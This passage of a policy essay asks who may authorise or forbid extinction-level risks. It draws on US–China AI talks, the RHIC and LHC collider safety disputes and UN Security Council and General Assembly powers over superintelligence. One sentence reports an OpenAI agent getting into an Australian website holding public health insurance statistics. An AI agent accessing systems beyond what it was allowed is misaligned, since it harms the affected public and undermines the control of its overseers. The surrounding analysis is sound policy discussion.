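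The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran those tests, built American nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power while also regulating its safety. Critics thought the commission played down dangers that got in the way of its other work, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would earn money from each model it allowed the company to release.

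### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government has promised to limit what its companies build.

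If the talks produced a treaty, it would bind only the two countries. Under international law, two governments can't create duties for a third country without its consent, though something like a binding Security Council resolution can. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and their governments' claims to speak for those people differ, since Chinese citizens can't vote out their national leaders.

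A treaty's effect on countries outside it depends on its terms. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. People in countries that had no part in the talks breathed cleaner air as a result, and they seem to have had little reason to object. The agreement's weakness was that France and China never joined, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

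An agreement between two governments to proceed could expose other countries to risks they had not accepted. Suppose the United States and China each allowed the other to build systems carrying a 1 percent risk of extinction. The rest of the world would face both risks, or about 2 percent in total if they are independent (1 − 0.99²). The deal might still be good for the other four fifths of humanity if an uncontrolled race would have exposed them to a 10 percent risk. They could reasonably prefer the deal to the race and still object that nobody had asked them.

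The incident channel raises a smaller version of the same issue. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. In response, governments adopted a treaty that year requiring countries to notify any state that a nuclear accident might affect. If the AI incident channel linked only the United States and China, other countries would have to find out about an incident for themselves, as Sweden did in 1986.

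### Forbidding the risk and accepting it

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects to the Sanders bill's aim of preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world" because the US Senate has no authority over Papua New Guinea. The Senate does lack that authority, and this counts even more heavily against its accepting the risk for other countries. If it can't forbid a laboratory in Papua New Guinea, it can't agree to a risk of death for the people who live there either.

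A national government has authority over companies on its own territory, so it may ban them from building superintelligence. Congress, for example, would be within its rights to do so even for foolish reasons. But a government that permits superintelligence is also making a decision for people in other countries, over whom it has no authority.

Bans do have downsides for foreigners. After Ansari's post, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. If he is American, he can vote against her party, but a patient in Peru with the same disease can't, even though she might lose the same cure. The Peruvian patient's complaint is weaker than that of someone put in danger, because countries don't generally owe one another new technology, but it still counts. A ban could also leave AI development to a government that takes less care.

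A government might also try to enforce a ban abroad. The summary from Sanders's office lists export controls and international agreements among the ways to keep other countries from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti argues that the United States and its allies should "prevent and deter" its development everywhere, because superintelligence built in any country threatens all the others. If he is right about the danger, this is something like self-defence, and a government doesn't need a neighbour's permission to stop the neighbour from endangering it. But the government would be judging the danger for itself, and the countries under pressure might judge it differently. This is why both bills tell their governments to seek international agreements.

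Most countries have no advanced AI developer to ban. Vanuatu, with roughly 330,000 people, could outlaw superintelligence without making any of them safer. It persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what larger countries owed to the rest on climate change, and it could try to do the same for AI.

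## How were tiny risks to the whole world authorised in physics?

Two physics laboratories have faced complaints that they were risking the destruction of the Earth without the world's agreement. The first was Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, in 1999, shortly before it switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashed gold nuclei together. The second was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 2008, over the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Both laboratories went ahead, and their physicists believed the danger was practically nil. Some of their most careful critics also thought it was very small, but objected to how the laboratories had made the decision.

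### Strangelets on Long Island

Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that the alarm began when a reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether RHIC might create a black hole. In the July 1999 issue the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it would not, but he mentioned that the collisions might produce something called a strangelet. Although he thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", journalists pursued the story.

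Ordinary atomic nuclei contain up and down quarks. Theorists have speculated that matter that also contains many strange quarks might be more stable, and a strangelet would be a tiny lump of it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, explained how one could be dangerous. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather a cloud of electrons and be as harmless as any other nucleus. One with a negative charge would attract a nucleus and might absorb it, become negative again and attract another. Once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might keep growing until it had turned the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

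John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster would require four unlikely things to be true at once. Strange matter would have to be stable without outside pressure, very small lumps of it would have to last for a while, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. The panel knew of no plausible reason to expect that the lumps would be negatively charged or that RHIC could make them.

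Since theories can be wrong, the physicists also looked for a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast-moving particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for billions of years, and it has no atmosphere to protect it. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

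The comparison has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies onward at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet would probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's two beams met head-on, and a strangelet might have come out slowly enough to survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these rare collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and a star that contained one would blow up in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that each gold collision had at most a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the limit on the yearly risk was

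10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or one in 50 million over the planned ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues noted that this limit has a gap too, because it fails if a strangelet lives long enough to do harm on Earth but decays before it can reach a star. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent listed several such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), but accepted that none of them weakened the theoretical arguments for safety.

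Kent also found that the physicists had misinterpreted their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, running it for that long would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, so it would not be safe. The Brookhaven panel made a worse mistake in the first version of its report. As Kent (2003) describes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the panel said that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error".

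After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the claim, and in the revised report it declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

The physicists' numbers were upper limits on the risk from RHIC, and Kent stressed that they were consistent with a true risk of zero. The panel stressed in its revised report that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves, though Kent notes that it had first made a different case in public. But officials and the public had received a reassurance that the evidence behind it did not support.

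### Black holes near Geneva

In 1999 the Brookhaven panel also dismissed the risk from black holes, calling an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists including Steven Giddings argued that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

In 2003 CERN's safety panel accepted that the LHC might produce black holes but said they would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that small black holes give off radiation and disappear, but nobody had observed this. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped persuade physicists of the prediction, co-wrote a paper that called evaporation an open question. Unruh told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes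 not to evaporate. CERN still wanted a stronger safety argument, because the whole planet was at stake.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, assumed that the black holes would not evaporate and asked how fast one would grow. Johnson explains that it would be far smaller than an atom, so it would pass through solid rock and rarely hit anything. If the universe has seven or more dimensions, the black hole would need billions of years to consume the Earth. With only five, it might need as little as 300,000 years, which was too short to be reassuring.

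So Giddings and Mangano looked for evidence from cosmic rays, which should already have made any black hole that the LHC could make. The Earth's survival proves little, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the planet, while one made in the LHC's head-on collisions might stay behind. They needed objects dense enough to stop the fast ones. Neutron stars are, but their magnetic fields slow cosmic rays down, which makes the collisions weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, are less dense but can still stop these black holes, and Giddings and Mangano found eight with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should already have destroyed those eight stars.

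CERN's safety panel then published its own summary, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The panel pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the LHC's for billions of years, and that the stability of the Earth, the Sun and dense stars showed that such collisions were harmless. According to Johnson, all five panel members worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, helped to review an argument that he had co-written.

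Johnson also noticed that the claims became more confident as the argument moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety panel wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee said the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger and cited the survival of the Sun, although Giddings and Mangano had not relied on ordinary stars. Johnson is slightly unfair to the safety panel when he says it had retreated almost entirely from the evaporation argument, because its summary still used that argument alongside the one from cosmic rays.

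Rainer Plaga, an outside astrophysicist, argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through a white dwarf, which would weaken their safety argument. He suggested raising the LHC's power in stages. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his arguments within three weeks but, as of late 2009, had not answered the one about white dwarfs. An electrical fault damaged the LHC in September 2008, and CERN restarted it a year later at half its designed energy or less. This was close to what Plaga had proposed, but CERN did it for unrelated reasons.

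Shortly before the LHC's planned start, John Ellis of CERN told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get it working, because people would soon see that the panel was right. Johnson objects that a slow-growing black hole could sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time, so a few weeks without incident would not prove the panel right. White dwarfs are still better evidence, because black holes would have had far longer to destroy them.

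### Who gave permission

The LHC had a stronger political mandate than any AI developer has. Representatives of CERN's member states govern it, and each state has one vote. In 2008 CERN had 20 member states, all European democracies, whose governments had agreed to build the collider. But those countries had only about 7 percent of the world's people, and their representatives relied on physicists, who told them there was no risk.

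The physicists who gave this advice had a stake in it. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a huge accelerator in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, which ended many careers. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had talked to seemed more worried about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. In the same talk where he gave his best answer, Ellis told CERN staff about an opinion poll in which most people had said that the LHC was not worth the risk. He said he was more worried about whether the LHC was safe from humanity than about whether humanity was safe from the LHC.

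Rivalry gave laboratories a reason to avoid delay. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN. The theorists who wrote that RHIC was safe for 500 million years worked at CERN. Their support seems more credible because it helped a competitor, but Johnson points out that CERN was planning similar heavy-ion collisions, which an alarm about strangelets would also have threatened.

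### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries, and no court decided whether the machine was safe.

A Zürich court dismissed a 2008 lawsuit because a treaty with Switzerland gives CERN immunity from legal process. The European Court of Human Rights received a request in August 2008 for emergency measures to stop the start-up, and refused it in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

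Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho could not easily sue CERN, so they sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii. The department had helped to pay for the collider, and they argued that American environmental law required it to write an impact statement first. In September 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. She ruled that the American contribution was too small a part of the project for that law to apply, so her court had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

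The appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on a different ground. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case. The court found his fear speculative. It also found that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the lack of an American impact statement could not cause the destruction he feared.

The plaintiff in the Zürich case also tried to make Germany use its position in CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. The German Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen, and that a general distrust of established physics was not enough. However large the feared harm, she had to show at least a conceivable link between it and the experiment. This rule is sensible, because otherwise anyone could stop any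 research by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Of all these decisions, this one came closest to the merits, but the judges assessed her argument and not the physics.

Johnson thinks a court could have gone further. In 1946 an American appeals court heard a railway's complaint that a coal mine might cause a landslide onto its trains. The lower court had thought a deadly accident too unlikely to justify stopping the mining. The appeals court disagreed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson also argues that CERN had enough dealings with a laboratory in Illinois for a court there to hear a case against it. He knew of nobody who had tried to sue there.

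A judge who did hear such a case would struggle to decide it. Ellis doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the white-dwarf paper, and nearly every expert witness would fear for their career or for the planet. Gillmor may have been right that the decision belonged in politics, but no political body had set a limit on the risk or was offering to set one.

### How small is small enough?

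Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that limit would have allowed a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton's limit was private, and the people whose lives were at stake did not know the project existed.

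Kent wanted a public standard for acceptable risk to replace privately drawn limits. He multiplied the one-in-50-million bound on the risk of catastrophe at RHIC by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious revised bound, one in 100,000, gave 60,000. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have let the experiment run if a radiation leak were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that a risk of killing everyone, with the same number of expected deaths, should be at least as hard to accept, unless the size of a catastrophe somehow makes it less bad.

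To keep the expected toll below one death, the probability of catastrophe would have to be lower than about one in six billion. Kent then compared this limit with British rules for storing solid nuclear waste, which were meant to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million a year. Applied to the world's population, the same standard would limit the risk of global catastrophe to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²² on his rough assumptions.

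People at CERN and Brookhaven considered a looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an experiment is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids big enough to cause mass extinctions, which hit the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent thought this a poor reason, since everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but that does not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent.

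One objection to Kent's own standard is that it leaves out the benefits. Physics might produce a discovery that saves many lives, and 10⁻¹⁵ is so small that even a remote hope of this could outweigh it. Kent partly accepted the point but replied that it changes the argument. A laboratory that relies on the benefits is claiming that the risk is worth taking, rather than negligible as Brookhaven and CERN claimed, and it must then ask for whom the risk is worth taking.

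He asked for generally agreed limits on the risk before anyone built the machine, though he did not expect everyone to agree on one number. He also asked for research on whether the machine could meet those limits, and for a debate that included experts with no stake in the project. Otherwise, he wrote, the decision would depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory chose to consult.

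The cosmologist Martin Rees went further in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), arguing that nobody should run an experiment with a conceivable doomsday outcome unless the general public, or a representative group of them, is satisfied that the risk is below the level they collectively regard as acceptable. He took this position even though he and Piet Hut had shown in 1983 that cosmic rays had caused far more high-energy collisions than any accelerator could, which made it very unlikely that a collider would destabilise empty space.

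Rees's rule requires collective authorisation, so one frightened person could not stop an experiment. It also sensibly leaves physicists to estimate the risk and the public to decide how much is too much. Satisfying the public that an experiment is within its limit is harder than having it choose the limit. A jury of ordinary citizens could choose one in a weekend, but to be satisfied that the LHC was within it, they would have had to trust physicists about white dwarfs, and would have needed some physicists with no stake in the answer. The rule also does not settle which public counts, and for a risk to the whole planet the only obvious answer is everyone.

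### Costs and benefits

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, preferred a calculation. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he estimated that RHIC would bring $2.1 billion in research benefits over ten years and cost $1.7 billion. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe over that period and valued the loss of humanity at about $500 trillion in present terms. In billions of dollars, the net benefit was

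2.1 − 1.7 − (0.000001 × 500,000) = −0.1.

On these numbers RHIC would lose $100 million, so Posner doubted it was worth running. But he admitted he had "plucked" the yearly research benefit out of the air, and Johnson shows how much the result depends on such guesses. With slightly higher benefits and a slightly lower value for each life, Johnson turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

The result is also sensitive to the value placed on each life. Posner used $50,000, because people demand little money to accept tiny risks. Studies of what workers earn for dangerous jobs suggest about $5 million. Johnson objects that a life is not worth less because the death was unlikely, and he seems right. With the higher figure, the loss Posner calculated becomes about $50 billion. If the physicists were right that the risk was zero, RHIC produced a net gain of $400 million. The calculation can't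 settle the dispute, because people disagree about the probability of disaster and the value of a life. It also offsets some people's losses with other people's gains, so a positive total would not show that those who stood to lose had agreed.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A published estimate can also mislead when everyone accepts its arithmetic. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

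P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The formula averages the probability of X when the argument holds and when it fails, weighting each case by how likely it is.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. The formula also needs the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for this in their own example. The result is

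P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.9999) + (0.001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in 10 million. That is about 100 times the figure in the report, and for eight billion people it raises the expected toll from 8 deaths to about 800. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the authors redid their calculation and got one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change.

The weak point is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. An activity can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. If the chance of a catastrophe in that case is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is about 1.1 in a billion, and the report's figure was nearly right.

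One in ten thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical research which suggests that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but the collider reports are not encouraging. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* describes how the case against dangerous black holes changed as new theory undermined old reassurances. The 1999 version relied on RHIC being too weak to make them, the 2003 version on their evaporation, and the 2008 version largely on evidence from dense stars. The conclusion that colliders are safe survived each change, which is some evidence that it is true, but each argument had sounded certain when it was published.

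A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 100 million, and the total in the example falls back to about one in a billion. This is the best defence of CERN's position, since Hawking's theory and the white dwarfs are different kinds of evidence. However, they are not fully independent. Kent made this point about RHIC, where the conclusions drawn from astronomical evidence also depended on theories about how strangelets behave.

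### What carries over to AI

The physicists put the danger at practically nothing, while Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates of a catastrophe from AI start at about 10 percent. Even a 5 percent risk would be 2.5 million times the one-in-50-million upper bound that Kent found unacceptable for RHIC. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", so it is irrelevant to object that worrying about minute chances of enormous disasters would forbid almost everything.

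Developers also have no evidence like that from white dwarfs, because nobody can observe superintelligent systems that have existed for billions of years. Earlier models have not killed everyone, but Dar and colleagues did not accept the equivalent argument for colliders. They knew that the Earth had survived many heavy-ion collisions at lower energies, but they looked for evidence at RHIC's energy because a new danger might begin there. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the appearance of humans among less intelligent animals, many of which fared badly as a result.

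The flawed-argument formula matters most if developers start to claim, as the physicists did, that they have shown the risk to be tiny. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of extinction from a new model at one in a million. Outside reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and a 5 percent chance of extinction if it does. The overall risk is then

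(0.000001 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005,

or one in 200. Even to bring it down to two in a million, twice the developer's own figure, the reviewers would have to think that the chance of a flaw was only one in 50,000. No argument about a technology this new deserves that much confidence, so a developer would have to make the system less dangerous even if the argument fails, for example by limiting what it can do.

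The physicists set a better example by publishing their arguments in full. This allowed Kent, an outsider with no access to Brookhaven, to find the mistake and make the panel correct it. Someone in Kent's position could not do the same with METR's review of Anthropic because of its redactions.

Lawsuits over AI might get further than the ones over the LHC. AI companies have no treaty immunity, and American courts plainly have power over those based in the United States. A plaintiff could quote Anthropic's prospectus, which would make it harder for the company to call the fear speculative. But judges would still have to decide whether a risk shared by everyone gives any one person the right to sue, and they might conclude, as Gillmor did, that the matter belongs to politics.

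Rees wrote his rule for experiments whose designers thought a disaster was almost impossible. If physicists needed the public's agreement for those experiments, an AI developer whose leaders speak of a chance of disaster above one in ten should need it at least as much.

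## Could the United Nations authorise or forbid the risk?

Martin Rees wanted the public to decide how much risk of doomsday to tolerate, and for a risk to the whole planet the public is everyone. The United Nations, to which 193 governments belong, is the closest thing to an assembly of everyone. It might claim the power to forbid the risk from advanced AI, which would mean ordering governments to stop anyone on their territory from building superintelligence. It might also claim the power to authorise the risk, which would mean deciding for humanity that somebody may go ahead although extinction remains possible. A body can have one of these powers without the other, so even if the United Nations could forbid the risk, it wouldn't necessarily be entitled to authorise it.

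### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order every government to stop AI development. Countries that join the UN accept its founding treaty, the Charter, which requires them to carry out the Council's decisions. An order needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

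Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must first find that something threatens or has broken the peace. It can then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, and if it thinks those inadequate it can authorise military action. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An AI system that no government could control would be easier to classify as a threat to the peace than an epidemic was.

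For most of its history the Council aimed Chapter VII at particular countries in particular crises. Then, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every country to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) traces the Council's counter-terrorism machinery to that resolution. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which required every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. Neither resolution had an end date, and both bound countries that had never signed a treaty on the subject.

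Resolution 1540 would be a good model for a rule about AI, because private companies are non-state groups too. The Council could order every government to criminalise the training of systems above a certain size and report to a committee on how it enforces the law. But resolution 1540 did not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals, and a similar rule for AI might leave governments free to build superintelligence themselves.

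India and Pakistan objected in 2004 that the Council was making law for the world, when the Charter had given it only the job of dealing with crises. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution anyway. The objection is serious, since 15 governments were writing rules for nearly 200. It is weaker against an emergency ban on a particular danger than against a permanent code for the whole AI industry.

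For now the Security Council veto makes any ban very unlikely. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and either government could veto a resolution. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

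The veto also favours whoever wants to build superintelligence, because nobody needs a Council resolution to train a model. But once a ban with no end date is in force, the veto can help keep it there, because lifting the ban takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. This let the United States and Britain keep sanctions on Iraq through the 1990s while other members wanted to ease them. The Council has since put end dates on many of its sanctions. An end date would make a ban on superintelligence less likely to outlast the danger, but it would also let any permanent member end the ban by vetoing its renewal.

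The Security Council has authorised deadly action before. In 1990 it let a coalition use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, knowing that people who had no say would die. But governments gave the Council its power in order to keep the peace, and allowing someone to risk everyone's life in return for new medicines or economic growth would fall outside that purpose.

The case for authorisation would be stronger if several countries were racing toward superintelligence and nobody could stop them. The Council might then permit one closely supervised project to end the race. The project would be justified by the danger it reduced, as a passenger is justified in taking the wheel when a bus driver collapses. The permission would not let the people running it do whatever they wanted once the race was over.

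### What the General Assembly and the Court could add

Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Important questions need two thirds of the votes, and the least populous two thirds of the members together have only about 8 percent of the world's people. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own business, such as its budget, so it has no legal power to authorise or forbid the risk.

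The Assembly's recommendations can have little effect on the countries that matter most. In 2005 it called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34. Britain voted against and continued to let scientists clone embryos for research. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, by 122 votes to one. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Most of the world's governments could likewise sign a treaty against superintelligence without slowing any developer.

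The Assembly has other tools. When a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. It adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, and it could convene a citizens' assembly.

The closest precedent for an opinion on AI is the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Assembly requested by 78 votes to 43. The judges recognised that these weapons could destroy all civilisation. They split seven to seven over the central paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. In it, the Court found that using the weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be unlawful when a country's survival was at stake.

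The Court might give a clearer answer to a narrower question, such as whether a government must assess and regulate the extinction risk that a company on its territory imposes on other countries. Even a firm yes would only describe an existing duty, which the Court has no means of enforcing. The Court also could not authorise the risk, because a finding that no existing law forbids building superintelligence would not amount to permission from the people in danger.

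### What the UN has done about AI so far

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI by consensus in August 2025, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). One is a scientific panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. In a preliminary report published a week before the governments met, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities.

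The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where every government has an equal seat. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". That mandate gives it no power to issue orders.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries by one count and nearly 170 by another. Its two co-chairs produced a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), the recurring themes included closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and protecting human rights and children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. EJIL: Talk! found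 that governments had said very little about where the world should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security, and that access to the technology was the only theme likely to lead to commitments.

Governments' own priorities partly shaped the agenda. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first. Most of the other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they don't measure public opinion, and a government whose hospitals have no computers has good reason to put capacity first. Still, the difference suggests that governments may not bring their people's worries to the talks.

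Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". He also describes a new UN commission on AI whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and its new co-chairs were still planning it in November.

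The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023, and on 23 September 2026 it heard from AI developers. Amodei told it that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested governments build better ways of evaluating AI, set common standards for testing it, and make narrow agreements that every country would support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He did not ask the Council to forbid anything his own company was building.

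Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He also said the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" for the sake of large benefits, which still leaves the industry to decide how much risk is acceptable.

At the same meeting, Bengio said that "the race is not a law of nature" and that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim to be trapped in it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of the most advanced AI. Licensing combines the powers to authorise and forbid, because an authority that can refuse a licence also decides when to grant one.

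Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that rapid progress was no reason to limit AI with new global structures, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), accused some large powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. The meeting ended without an agreement. On the same day, the Australian prime minister disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a website holding his country's public health insurance statistics. Australia had no seat on the Council that year and no vote in the United States, where OpenAI is based.

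In a Security Council debate on 24 November, Guterres called AI "a question of power", according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*, and said that most countries had had little say in it. The same week, an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian reports give 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted for the resolution, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the United States, Britain and the EU objected. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

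The draft neither forbids nor permits any AI system, and it does not cover military uses. No government objected when the Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue, but fifteen months later 57 governments voted against a text about supporting them. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure.

### Would a UN decision be legitimate?

The Security Council's legal power to issue an order does not settle whether it has the right to issue one. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of legitimacy for international institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak countries often have little choice about joining. They also don't require worldwide democracy,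 because the conditions for it don't yet exist.

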